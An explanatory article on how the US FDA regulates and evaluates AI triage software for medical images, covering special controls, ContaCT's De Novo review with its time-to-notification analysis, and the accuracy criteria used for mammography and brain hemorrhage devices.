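# How the FDA Evaluates AI Triage Software for Medical Images: Diagnostic Accuracy, Time Saved and Clinical Benefit

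## What triage software does and how it reaches the US market

Triage software for medical images analyzes a scan shortly after a hospital takes it. If it finds signs of an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain, it either alerts a clinician or moves the scan up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan, and the software affects only the order and timing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these programs computer-aided triage and notification (CADt) and regulates them as medical devices under federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080.

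Triage software is meant to save time, but the tests manufacturers submit to the FDA mostly measure how accurately it sorts scans and how fast it runs. Better outcomes for patients depend on several further steps: an alert, a shorter wait, an earlier report and earlier treatment. Any of these steps can fail to follow from the one before.

### One head CT, with and without the software

A patient comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. The physician suspects a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain) and orders a CT scan of the head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive, and the scan joins the radiologist's reading queue. In the simplest arrangement, radiologists read scans in the order they arrive. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at the FDA, treat this as the standard of care against which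 to compare triage in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*.

A hospital with triage software also sends the images to the program. The hospitals in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) used BriefCase, a line of triage products from Aidoc, to flag blood clots in the lung arteries. Images went from the archive to a private cloud, where the software gave one yes-or-no answer per examination. A yes triggered a notification at the radiologist's workstation.

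The example below uses invented times to show how the minutes are spent. Four scans are ahead of the patient's, the radiologist has just opened the first, and each takes ten minutes to read and report.

| Event | Without triage software | With triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Scan complete | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Software finishes its analysis | – | 10:04 |
| Alert reaches the radiologist | – | 10:05 |
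| Radiologist opens the scan | 10:40 | 10:10 |
| Radiologist issues the report | 10:50 | 10:20 |
| Treatment starts | 11:20 | 10:50 |

Processing time is how long the software takes to run, which is four minutes in this example if the images reach it immediately. Time to notification runs from the end of the scan to the alert and is five minutes. Waiting time is how long the scan sits in the queue before a radiologist opens it, and it falls from 40 minutes to 10. Reading time runs from opening the scan to finishing the interpretation. Reading the scan and writing the report together take ten minutes with or without the software. Report turnaround time runs from the end of the scan to the first report, so it falls from 50 minutes to 20. Time to treatment falls from 80 minutes to 50 if measured from the scan, though many hospitals measure it from the patient's arrival.

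The software saves 30 minutes only by moving the patient's scan ahead in the queue. If the radiologist had been idle at 10:00, they would have opened the scan five minutes before the alert arrived, and the software would have saved no time. The three scans that the patient's scan overtook each wait ten minutes longer. The last row of the table, which has treatment starting 30 minutes sooner, assumes that the surgeon, the operating room and everything else needed after the report are also ready 30 minutes sooner.

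Some devices alert a specialist directly. The first triage device on the US market, Viz.ai's ContaCT, analyzes CT angiograms, scans that show the blood vessels, for a blocked large artery in the brain. According to the device record republished by Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, it sends suspicious images to a neurovascular specialist. The specialist can look at them while the scan is still in the radiologist's queue. Treatment might then start earlier even if the radiologist's waiting time does not change, so a study that measured only time in the queue would miss the benefit.

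### Triage, detection and diagnosis

The FDA regulates triage software separately from other software that analyzes images for radiologists. Detection software (CADe) marks places in an image, such as possible nodules on a chest X-ray. Diagnosis software (CADx) deals with a lesion that someone has already found, and the FDA's *Product Classification* database describes its task as helping users characterize lesions. A combined type (CADe/x) can do both. Under the FDA's entry for fracture software of this type, the software may report a fracture's presence, location and characteristics. In comments on a petition about these devices, the American College of Radiology (ACR) listed four types, including triage software, each under its own regulation.

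A triage device may only tell the clinician that a scan looks urgent, and the radiologist has to find out why. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that wrote the category into federal code, prohibits the device from marking the original image or directing the reader to a specific location in it. Software that added an arrow pointing to a bleed would be a different kind of device.

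The same definition bars the software from removing cases from the reading queue. Ordinary reading continues in parallel, so a radiologist still reads every unflagged scan in turn. This makes a missed hemorrhage less dangerous than it would be if the software decided which scans a person reads. The patient may still wait a little longer than they would have without the software, because flagged scans may have moved ahead in the queue.

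### How a device reaches the market

The FDA places medical devices in three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Most software that processes medical images is in class II. By law, however, any device that was not in commercial distribution before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, however low its risk, and needs premarket approval unless the FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device already sold without such approval.

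A device with no precedent can reach the market through De Novo classification. The manufacturer asks the FDA to put the new type of device in class I or II, arguing that rules less strict than premarket approval can reasonably assure its safety and effectiveness. Viz.ai filed its request for ContaCT on September 29, 2017. The FDA granted it on February 13, 2018, creating the category of triage devices.

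Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They choose a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on the market, and submit evidence that theirs is substantially equivalent to it. They do not have to justify the device category again.

To judge substantial equivalence, the FDA compares a new product with an existing one. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a guide by FDA staff, list intended use, design, performance, safety, effectiveness and labeling among the points to compare. If the FDA agrees that the products are substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new one. Trade journalists often write "approval" in headlines, but that term properly applies to class III devices. The FDA received a submission for the triage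 product Annalise Enterprise on November 28, 2025 and found it substantially equivalent on March 3, 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The 510(k) route is the normal one for medical AI of every kind. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reported that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorized through 2025 had come through it.

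Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of class II device, on top of the general rules for all devices. For triage software, they cover testing and labeling and require evidence of "effective triage". When the FDA set up the category, it tied these controls to five risks. One is that the software fails to prioritize a scan with a positive finding and so delays that patient's care. Another is that its alerts delay the review of other patients' images.

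In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes Annalise Enterprise, petitioned the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review if its maker met certain conditions. The petition drew more than 45 public comments, most of them opposed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that one clearance does not show that a company can develop the next device properly. It also said that, for one product code in this family, it had put every submission that it eventually cleared over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. The denial may not be final, since the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) page lists a further Federal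 Register notice on the same exemption for September 16.

### Two product codes and a count

The FDA files triage devices under two product codes, which are three-letter labels for narrower groups within a regulation. QAS covers triage and notification software, and QFM covers prioritization software for lesions. Their definitions are nearly identical, and under both, the device may not give any information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. Most products for strokes and brain hemorrhages are under QAS, while many for mammograms and chest X-rays are under QFM. Software for the same condition can fall under either code. For example, software that flags a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is under QFM if it analyzes X-rays and under QAS if it analyzes CT scans.

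Mastrianni and colleagues put the number of cleared triage devices at more than 87 in November 2025. Later counts for the two product codes add up to 127. *Product code QAS*, a page on an unofficial site that uses the FDA's open data, listed 87 authorizations from 31 companies by September 2026, including ContaCT. For the other code, Innolitics' *QFM · Radiological Computer-Assisted Prioritization Software For Lesions* listed 40 by June. The number has since grown. On November 19, 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced clearance of a2z-Omni-Triage, its third triage device for CT of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). Only one of the three is on the September list.

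These figures count authorizations, not products. A new version of an old program can need a new 510(k). In June, Aidoc accounted for 25 of the 85 clearances in Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software*, all under the BriefCase name. One clearance can also cover several conditions. The new a2z device flags nine findings, including bowel perforation and a fractured tailbone, according to Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*.

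### Measuring accuracy

The special controls require standalone testing, which measures the software's accuracy with no clinician using it. The manufacturer runs the software on scans whose correct answers are already known and counts how often its results match those answers. A test set might contain 1,000 head CTs, 100 of which show a hemorrhage.

| | Hemorrhage | No hemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
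| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-diseased cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease, here 10%. Mastrianni and colleagues calculate sensitivity and specificity only over the scans that the software processed. If a scan never reaches the software, perhaps because of a network fault, the patient goes without an alert, but the failure does not lower either figure.

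Half of the flags in the table are false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If only 2% of scans showed a hemorrhage, the same software would correctly flag 18 of the 20 hemorrhages in 1,000 scans and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. Sensitivity and specificity would not change. Petrick and colleagues point out that this stability lets manufacturers enrich a test set by adding enough diseased cases to measure, which is sensible when the disease is rare. But the proportion of false alarms can be far lower in an enriched test than in a radiologist's daily work, and every false alarm moves a scan without the disease up the queue.

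Most such programs compute a score for each scan and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hemorrhages and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal, one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the plot to a single number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen non-diseased one, with ties counted as half:

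AUC = P(diseased score > non-diseased score) + ½ P(equal scores)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random scoring, and an AUC of 1 means that every diseased scan scores higher than every healthy one. The FDA's entry for QFM mentions an AUC above 95% (0.95), but the QAS entry has no such criterion. AUC does not depend on prevalence either. It covers all thresholds, whereas a hospital runs the software at only one, and the radiologist in the lung-clot example saw only a yes or a no.

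None of these quantities measures time saved. A device with an AUC of 0.99 saves no waiting time if a radiologist would have opened the patient's scan immediately anyway, while a less accurate device might save half an hour in a hospital with a long queue. If the benefit of triage software is saving time, what evidence of that must a manufacturer provide?

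## What the regulation means by "effective triage"

A manufacturer must give the FDA test results showing that its triage device "will provide effective triage". The FDA did not define that phrase in the regulation. It gave one example, quicker review of the scans the software prioritizes, and left open what else might count. Whether a manufacturer must show that its device saves time depends on whether that example is a requirement or only an illustration.

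### The wording of the special controls

Four of the special controls are relevant to what the regulation means by "effective triage." Three are testing requirements in paragraph (b)(1), and one is a labeling requirement in paragraph (b)(2).

| Provision | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| (b)(1)(ii) | A description of the datasets and the test protocols, fixed in advance, for assessing whether the device will provide effective triage. Improved time to review appears here as an example. |
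| (b)(1)(iii) | Test results that demonstrate effective triage, based on "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness" |
| (b)(1)(iv) | Protocols and results of standalone performance testing |
| (b)(2)(vi) | A summary of the tests on the label, covering triage effectiveness (with the same example), the diagnostic accuracy of the algorithms, and the statistical uncertainty of the results |

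Effective triage and standalone performance are separate requirements. A manufacturer that reports only its software's sensitivity and specificity has addressed (b)(1)(iv) but must still satisfy (b)(1)(iii). The FDA also separates the two on the label, where a hospital should find both how well the device triages and how accurate its algorithm is. Under (b)(1)(iii), the manufacturer must also test enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate performance in each.

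The full example is "improved time to review of prioritized images for pre-specified clinicians". This time is measured until one of those clinicians looks at the images, so an unopened alert does not improve it. "Improved" also implies a comparison that an accuracy test does not need, presumably with how long the review would have taken without the software.

Taken alone, though, the example is a weak test, because the prioritized images include those the software flags wrongly. A program that flagged one scan in ten at random would pass, since those scans would be read sooner. Faster review is useful only if the flagged patients tend to be the sick ones, so a manufacturer with good timing data still needs accuracy data.

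The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, AUC or number of minutes. Its wording also allows for a forecast, since the results must show that the device *will* provide effective triage, and the measure must *estimate* clinical effectiveness from a test dataset. A manufacturer can meet both requirements before any hospital has used the device on a patient.

### Must a manufacturer show that its device saves time?

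On a strict reading, the regulation requires manufacturers to show that the device saves time. The device is meant to get urgent scans read sooner, and the only example the FDA gave, which it used twice, was about time. "Clinical effectiveness" also sounds like an effect on clinicians or patients, which a manufacturer would struggle to show without timing data.

The permissive reading treats time only as an example, because the FDA introduced it with "e.g." and asked for "an appropriate measure" without specifying one. A manufacturer could therefore use a measure other than time, perhaps even accuracy, if the FDA's reviewers agreed that it was appropriate.

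On the same day, the FDA published a similar regulation that helps in choosing between these readings. It covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion looks cancerous. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a page of the government's online edition of federal regulations, closely parallels the triage rule. It requires manufacturers to show that the software improves readers' performance, using "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" such as sensitivity and specificity. At the same point in the triage rule, the FDA referred instead to a measure of clinical effectiveness. It could evidently have asked for accuracy there too if it had wanted that. But the comparison also weakens the strict reading, because the FDA could have asked for appropriate measures of time and did not.

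Both rules list standalone testing as a separate item. In the cancer rule, standalone testing cannot satisfy the item before it, because testing the software alone does not show whether radiologists do better with its help. If the FDA structured the triage rule the same way, (b)(1)(iii) covers what the device achieves in use and (b)(1)(iv) covers the software by itself.

A defender of the permissive reading could answer that one set of results may satisfy two requirements. That seems right, but the manufacturer would still need to explain why its accuracy figures fairly estimate clinical effectiveness. It might argue, for example, that hospitals have long queues and radiologists open flagged scans first, so a more sensitive device will shorten the wait for a larger number of sick patients. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on facts about hospitals that accuracy tests don't measure.

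The strict reading adds a requirement that the FDA did not write. The permissive reading correctly treats time as optional, but it is too broad if it automatically accepts any good accuracy result as proof of effective triage. The wording best fits a duty to choose a measure and justify it.

Leaving the measure open also made practical sense, because the time a device saves depends on hospital conditions that a manufacturer doesn't control, including how many scans arrive and how many radiologists are on duty. Five years after the ContaCT decision, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), a group that included FDA scientists, wrote in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that the field still lacked quantitative methods for evaluating how much waiting time a device saves. That gap has since narrowed. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New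 Medical Devices* now includes a simulator, published in May 2026, that manufacturers can use before clearance to estimate both the time saved for some patients and the delays for others.

### How Viz.ai tested ContaCT

The special controls date from the FDA's 2018 decision on ContaCT, the Viz.ai software that alerts a specialist to a blocked large artery in the brain. The agency's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, is therefore the best available evidence of what it meant by them. The FDA labeled passages of the summary with the special control each one addressed.

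ContaCT traces the large arteries on a CT angiogram and measures how far the contrast dye extends along them. If the dye extends less than 60 millimeters, the software sends the alert. Viz.ai tested it on 300 existing angiograms from two US sites, about half of which showed a blockage. The patients were older than 22 and had undergone a stroke assessment. The company could exclude scans with technical problems, such as metal artifacts, missing slices or badly timed contrast. Neuroradiologists decided which scans showed signs of a blockage, and an additional neuroradiologist resolved disagreements.

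Sensitivity was 87.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 81.2% to 92.5%. Specificity was 89.6%, with an interval of 83.7% to 93.9%. The software missed blockages in about 18 of the roughly 150 scans that had one, and raised false alarms on about 16 of the roughly 150 that didn't. Sensitivity and specificity were the two primary results, and both beat goals set before the test, but the FDA removed the goals from the public summary, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they were.

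ContaCT's AUC was 0.91, and the FDA wrote that this demonstrated the "ability of the device to effectively triage". That statement plainly fits the permissive reading, under which accuracy is enough. But the FDA also compared notification times, so ContaCT is not a clear precedent for that reading.

Viz.ai did not study how clinicians perform with and without the software. It said this was because ContaCT has no diagnostic output beyond the notification.

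### The 51-minute difference

The time comparison was a secondary analysis. In usual care, a radiologist reads the scan, spots the blockage and phones or pages the responsible specialist, then notes the time of that contact in the report. Viz.ai measured the usual-care time to notification from the end of the scan to that contact. It could find the time of contact in only 85 of the 300 reports. The comparison used the 44 of those cases in which there was a blockage and ContaCT had detected it.

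| Time to notification, in minutes (44 cases) | Usual care | ContaCT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (95% confidence interval) | 58.72 (46.21 to 71.23) | 7.32 (5.51 to 9.13) |
| Median | 51.50 | 5.60 |
| Standard deviation | 41.14 | 5.95 |

The mean difference was 51.40 minutes and the median was 44.78 minutes. ContaCT was earlier in 42 of the 44 cases, by 6 minutes to almost three and a half hours. When a radiologist was earlier, it was by at most 12.7 minutes.

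The usual-care times came from real emergencies, whereas ContaCT's came from the retrospective test, in which no specialist received an alert while a patient was waiting for treatment. ContaCT's time was almost all processing, since sending the alert took seconds. The FDA called the two measures "directly analogous", but this overstates their similarity. A radiologist who has spoken to a specialist on the phone knows that the message has arrived, while an alert may wait until the specialist looks at the screen. If that took ten minutes on average, the mean saving would fall from 51 minutes to 41.

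Strictly speaking, Viz.ai did not measure the regulation's own example, time to review, either. Time to review ends when a designated clinician looks at the images, but this comparison ended at notification. The FDA accepted the substitute in the decision that created the category, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading that allows only time to review. The decision is still consistent with a looser reading that requires some kind of time benefit.

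The 51.40-minute saving also applies only to patients whose blockage the software found, because the others get no alert. With a sensitivity of 87.8%, the mean saving across all patients with a blockage would be about 45 minutes, even if every other assumption held.

The FDA's summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 36.32 to 58.72 minutes for the mean difference, but the upper end looks like a mistake. It is identical to the usual-care mean, and the interval is not centered on the mean difference of 51.40 minutes, as it would be under the standard calculation for paired measurements. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the interval would run from about 38.8 to 64.0 minutes if the two times were uncorrelated across cases, and no correlation, however strong, would bring the upper end below 62. The apparent mistake does not change the conclusion, because every version of the interval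 lies far above zero.

However, the sample of 44 cases is small for characterizing performance in important subgroups, which a manufacturer should be able to do under (b)(1)(iii). If Viz.ai had split the cases into two equal groups with the same spread, each group's estimate would have had a margin of about 18 minutes either way.

### Could the choice of cases explain the difference?

The FDA acknowledged that the 44 cases might not be typical, since Viz.ai could include only those with a recorded notification time. It judged that the 51.40-minute difference was large enough to outweigh any resulting bias, and that the result would probably still be statistically significant if all the correctly flagged cases had usable records.

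Rough arithmetic supports this. ContaCT correctly flagged about 132 of the roughly 150 blockages, so about 88 of those flagged have no usual-care time. In the worst case for Viz.ai, a radiologist reached the specialist the moment each of those 88 scans ended. If the software took its usual 7 minutes, its notification would have come 7 minutes after the radiologist's each time, and the mean saving across all 132 would be about 12 minutes. Even that is nearly four standard errors above zero, so chance would be a poor explanation for it. The FDA was therefore right that ContaCT's notifications came earlier on average.

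The size of the saving is much less certain. If radiologists notified specialists twice as fast in the 88 unrecorded cases as in the recorded ones, taking about 29 minutes, the overall mean saving would drop to about 32 minutes. There is some reason to suspect such a gap, because all of these patients had undergone a stroke assessment, and if a specialist was already at the scanner, the radiologist had no call to make or record. The bias could also run in the other direction, because radiologists may have been more careful to record the time when they had acted quickly.

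As its one outside check, the FDA cited published averages of more than 60 minutes for notification in usual care, so the 44 patients do not seem to have waited unusually long. But at least one of those averages was for notifying a comprehensive stroke center, which may be a different hospital from the one that scanned the patient. A call between hospitals could easily take longer than a call within one building.

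This arithmetic does not account for the difference between a retrospective test and live use. In practice, a slow network, an unsuitable scan or an unanswered phone would reduce the time saved, and adding more recorded cases from the same study would not show by how much.

### Benefits and risks

The FDA's full list of risks for the category has five entries:

1. The software fails to prioritize a scan with a positive finding, and the patient's care is delayed or incorrect.
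2. Its alerts push other patients' images further down the queue.
3. Someone uses it on the wrong kind of patient, or on images from incompatible equipment or settings, and it sends inappropriate alerts.
4. The software breaks down and produces no result, a late result or a wrong one.
5. Clinicians use its output to interpret the scan or as an aid to diagnosis, which is outside its intended use.

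The FDA listed the same mitigations for all five risks, "certain" testing under (b)(1) and "certain" labeling under (b)(2). Some risks clearly match a specific requirement. For example, manufacturers must describe the compatible scanners on the label, which addresses the third risk. The second risk has no obvious matching requirement. The special controls don't expressly require manufacturers to measure how long their alerts delay other patients.

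For ContaCT, the FDA described these risks as minor because the software runs alongside usual care and radiologists still read every scan. In the FDA's analysis, a true positive means the specialist becomes involved sooner. With a false positive, the specialist loses a little time previewing the images, checking them on a diagnostic system and disregarding the case. A true negative changes nothing. A false negative produces no alert, so care proceeds as it would have without the software, and the FDA concluded that "there is no risk compared to standard of care for the patient".

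The FDA weighed these risks against the benefit of earlier notification, which might allow a patient to receive clot removal or a clot-dissolving drug in time. Robert Ochs, then the agency's acting deputy director for radiological health, said in the FDA's press release that earlier notification could reduce the time to treatment. The link between earlier notification and earlier treatment came from published research on stroke, and Viz.ai had not measured it. The FDA acknowledged in its benefit-risk table that ContaCT only notifies the specialist, and that getting the patient to the operating room depends on the regional health system.

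The FDA's estimate of the burden of false alarms depends on how many there are. In Viz.ai's test, about half of the scans showed a blockage, so most alerts were correct. If only one scan in ten showed a blockage, 1,000 scans would produce about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones. Each false alert might still take a specialist only a minute or two to dismiss, but more than half of the interruptions would be unnecessary, and specialists might start to respond to alerts more slowly.

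The claim about missed cases is sound for ContaCT as the FDA described it. The software alerts a specialist without changing the radiologist's queue, so a patient it misses keeps the same place. This assumes that nobody takes the absence of an alert to mean the scan is normal. If a busy radiologist did, the fifth risk the FDA listed would have led to the first, and the patient would be worse off than under usual care.

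The claim is harder to extend to devices that reorder the radiologist's reading list. If the device misses a patient's condition, flagged patients can move ahead of that patient, who can end up worse off than under usual care.

### ContaCT as a precedent

The FDA concluded that the test data and the published evidence "in combination, establish effective triage" compared with usual care. It also wrote that the mean difference of 51.40 minutes "quantifies effective triage" for the cases that ContaCT caught.

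Supporters of either reading can cite this decision. Viz.ai presented a time benefit, and the FDA used it in its conclusion on (b)(1)(iii). But accuracy was the primary result and time the secondary one, and the FDA never had to decide whether accuracy alone would have been enough. The decision fits the middle position best, because Viz.ai chose a measure other than the regulation's example and the FDA explained, with evidence about stroke care, why that measure mattered to patients.

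Later manufacturers could use ContaCT as a predicate even if their devices targeted a different disease. CureMetrix's *510(k) Summary* (2018) names it as the predicate for cmTriage, which prioritizes mammograms and belongs to the other product code, QFM. The FDA's database entry for that code contains the 95% figure for AUC, which ContaCT, at 0.91, would not have met. In the same entry, the FDA wrote that these devices establish effective triage in a specialist's queue through high sensitivity and specificity, which comes close to saying that accuracy alone can be enough.

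The FDA's entry for QAS, ContaCT's code, has no such sentence, although the same special controls apply to both codes. A database entry cannot change the regulation, so a QFM manufacturer still needs an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness. But the QFM entry shows that the FDA is willing to treat accuracy as that measure, at least for these devices. The entry refers to triage within a specialist's queue, but a manufacturer can calculate an AUC without any information about a queue.

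## Standalone accuracy as evidence of effective triage

For many triage devices, the main evidence of effective triage is a standalone test, even though the test uses old scans and involves no reading queue.

### How manufacturers build the test

A manufacturer can get a representative sample by collecting every eligible scan from several hospitals over a set period, as Petrick and colleagues describe, but this is slow when the disease is rare. If 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, finding 400 cancers this way would take about 80,000 mammograms. According to the FDA's (2019) clearance documents, CureMetrix tested its mammogram software, cmTriage, on 400 cancers and only 855 normal exams, so cancers made up 32% of the test set.

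The test scans should come from different patients and hospitals than the training scans. Petrick and colleagues warn against randomly splitting one hospital's scans into a training set and a test set, because the two sets will resemble each other more than they resemble scans from elsewhere. DeepHealth tested Saige-Q, its competing mammogram device, on exams from sites that had never supplied the company with data, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics' website.

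The manufacturer also needs a reference standard, the answer it will treat as correct for each scan. In mammography, a biopsy can confirm a cancer. For a normal exam, both companies required a negative reading and no sign of cancer at follow-up two years later. Head CT scans rarely come with anything as definitive as a biopsy, so manufacturers rely on experts. Harrison.ai did this for a version of Annalise Enterprise that checks plain CT scans for acute infarcts (brain tissue that has died from a stroke). According to the summary the FDA (2026) published, at least two neuroradiologists judged most of the scans and a third settled disagreements. They could consult more advanced imaging of the same patients, which shows infarcts better than plain CT.

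The definition of the disease also affects the result. Harrison.ai counted only infarcts of at least 5 milliliters and left out those in the brainstem, so failing to flag a brainstem stroke doesn't lower the software's measured sensitivity.

Manufacturers usually set accuracy goals in advance and often require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed each goal. This makes small tests harder to pass. To show sensitivity above 80%, the software has to catch about 87% of diseased scans if the test includes 150 of them, but about 83% if it includes 1,000.

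Manufacturers then split the results into subgroups. The AUC of cmTriage was 0.972 for cancers that appeared as calcium deposits and 0.941 for those that appeared as masses. Petrick and colleagues write that the FDA mostly uses such figures for labeling, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Many tests include too few cases for reliable subgroup results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a survey of 691 AI devices of all kinds, reports a median of 300 cases per test among the devices with a reported sample size, and lists only 31 devices with demographic data.

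### Why radiologists are usually absent

When clinicians have to interpret a device's output, the FDA generally wants evidence of how they perform with it, according to Petrick and colleagues. The usual method is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret scans with and without the software. Detection software that circles a possible nodule needs a reader study because the radiologist has to decide whether the circled area is a nodule. A triage device prompts the radiologist to open a scan sooner and, in principle, gives them nothing to interpret. Viz.ai gave much the same reason for not running a reader study of ContaCT.

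A typical reader study wouldn't measure triage, because the readers work through a fixed set of cases and there is no queue for the software to reorder. It could still reveal whether radiologists use the flags for diagnosis, looking harder for a bleed when a case is flagged and less carefully when it isn't. The FDA lists diagnostic use of the output among the risks of triage devices, and a standalone test cannot show whether it happens.

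In the early years, the FDA consistently treated triage devices differently from detection and diagnosis devices. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) compared 45 AI devices on the US market with 12 on the Japanese market as of June 2021. All 31 US triage devices had reached the market on standalone tests. Detection and diagnosis devices had gone through reader studies, except for updates to existing products.

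Japan had no triage devices, so the two countries' requirements for triage cannot be compared directly. Japan's regulator did not tie the kind of test to the kind of device. It accepted standalone tests for nine devices and reader studies for three. The two countries differed most on software that finds polyps during a colonoscopy. The US device had gone through a randomized trial of 685 patients, in which doctors found precancerous polyps in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Japan accepted standalone tests for the same kind of product. The FDA therefore asked for less evidence from triage devices because they are not supposed to change what the doctor finds, not because it was lenient about AI in general.

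Yuba and Iwasaki suggest that Japan may have less need for triage because it has 111 CT scanners per million people, compared with 43 in the US, but does a similar number of exams per person, so each American scanner produces more images. This explanation seems weak, because triage software helps patients who are waiting for a radiologist, and extra scanners don't shorten that wait.

More recent surveys suggest that testing with clinicians is still uncommon. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined the public documents for 717 radiology AI devices authorized through June 2024. Only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human user, and 33 had been tested prospectively. These figures cover all radiology AI, so the share for triage devices alone could be lower.

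### The 95% criterion for QFM devices

The FDA's wording for QFM devices, "high sensitivity and specificity >95% AUC", is grammatically unclear, but manufacturers have read it as requiring an AUC above 0.95. DeepHealth called this threshold a "requirement" of the product code. In the summary published by the FDA (2025), MedCognetics made meeting it the primary objective of its test of CogNet AI-MT+, another mammogram device.

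| Device | Type of mammogram | Cancers / non-cancers | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmTriage | 2D | 400 / 855 | 0.951 (0.937 to 0.964) |
| Saige-Q | 2D | 501 / 832 | 0.966 (0.957 to 0.975) |
| Saige-Q | 3D (tomosynthesis) | 517 / 1,011 | 0.985 (0.979 to 0.990) |
| CogNet AI-MT+ | 3D (tomosynthesis) | 403 / 403 | 0.955 (0.936 to 0.970) |

Saige-Q's AUC is comfortably above 0.95. The other two devices meet the criterion only if it applies to the estimate rather than to the lower end of the confidence interval, which is below 0.94 for both. The FDA still cleared both. A device with a true AUC of 0.94 would have about a one-in-eight chance of scoring above 0.95 on a test as precise as MedCognetics'.

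The companies also compared their software with radiologists, using data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. The median radiologist in those data had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. With its threshold set to match that sensitivity, cmTriage had a specificity of 88.5%. Saige-Q reached 92.2% on 2D mammograms and 98.3% on 3D ones.

I think this comparison has two problems. The first is that CureMetrix didn't use cmTriage's default threshold for its main result. At the default, sensitivity is 93%, but specificity is 76.3%, below the 82.6% that CureMetrix had taken as the bottom of the acceptable range for radiologists.

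The second problem is the choice of normal exams. Both companies used exams that a radiologist had read as negative. DeepHealth stated that it left out the radiologists' false alarms, women who were recalled for more tests and found not to have cancer. Choosing normal exams this way gives the radiologists who first read them a specificity of 100%, so 88.9% is too low a benchmark for the software.

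Saige-Q's specificity might have been substantially lower if DeepHealth had tested it on women who were recalled but didn't have cancer. CureMetrix used a recall rate of 9.6% for radiologists, which implies that they recall about 9% of women without cancer. If Saige-Q flagged half of those women, its specificity on 2D mammograms would be about 88% instead of 92%, roughly the same as the median radiologist's. Its true specificity could be higher or lower than 88%.

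### The 80% goal for QAS devices

The FDA's entry for QAS has no accuracy criterion, but in practice manufacturers tend to aim for 80%. Harrison.ai described 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as the "typical, but not prescriptive" bar for triage devices. Three summaries of brain hemorrhage devices on Innolitics' website fit that description:

| Device | Goal for lower confidence limit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
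|---|---|---|---|
| Brainomix 360 Triage ICH (Innolitics) | 80% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| InferRead CT Stroke.AI (Innolitics) | 80% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| NeuroICH (Innolitics) | 80% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

*Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* (Haq, Derhab and colleagues, 2024), a review of 29 stroke triage devices, also describes 80% as the goal for clearance. Yuba and Iwasaki wrote that triage devices must show 90% or higher, but the least sensitive triage device on their own list caught 84.3% of cases, and ContaCT was below 90% on both measures.

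The two codes' criteria are closer than they look, because QAS manufacturers typically apply the 80% goal to the lower confidence limit. With 150 diseased scans, they need an observed sensitivity of about 87%. If the scores of diseased and non-diseased scans follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each, and an AUC of 0.95 to about 88% each.

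The FDA has also cleared devices with sensitivities below 80%. Rapid NCCT Stroke, cleared in March 2023 according to the FDA's database, detects blocked large arteries on plain CT, where they are hard to see. Its sensitivity was 63.5%, according to Innolitics, and it still outperformed the human readers in the same test. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke* gives a sensitivity of 69.6% for a similar device. Innolitics reports 76.4% for a third device, Methinks NCCT Stroke, compared with 50.0% for expert radiologists and 37.7% for non-experts.

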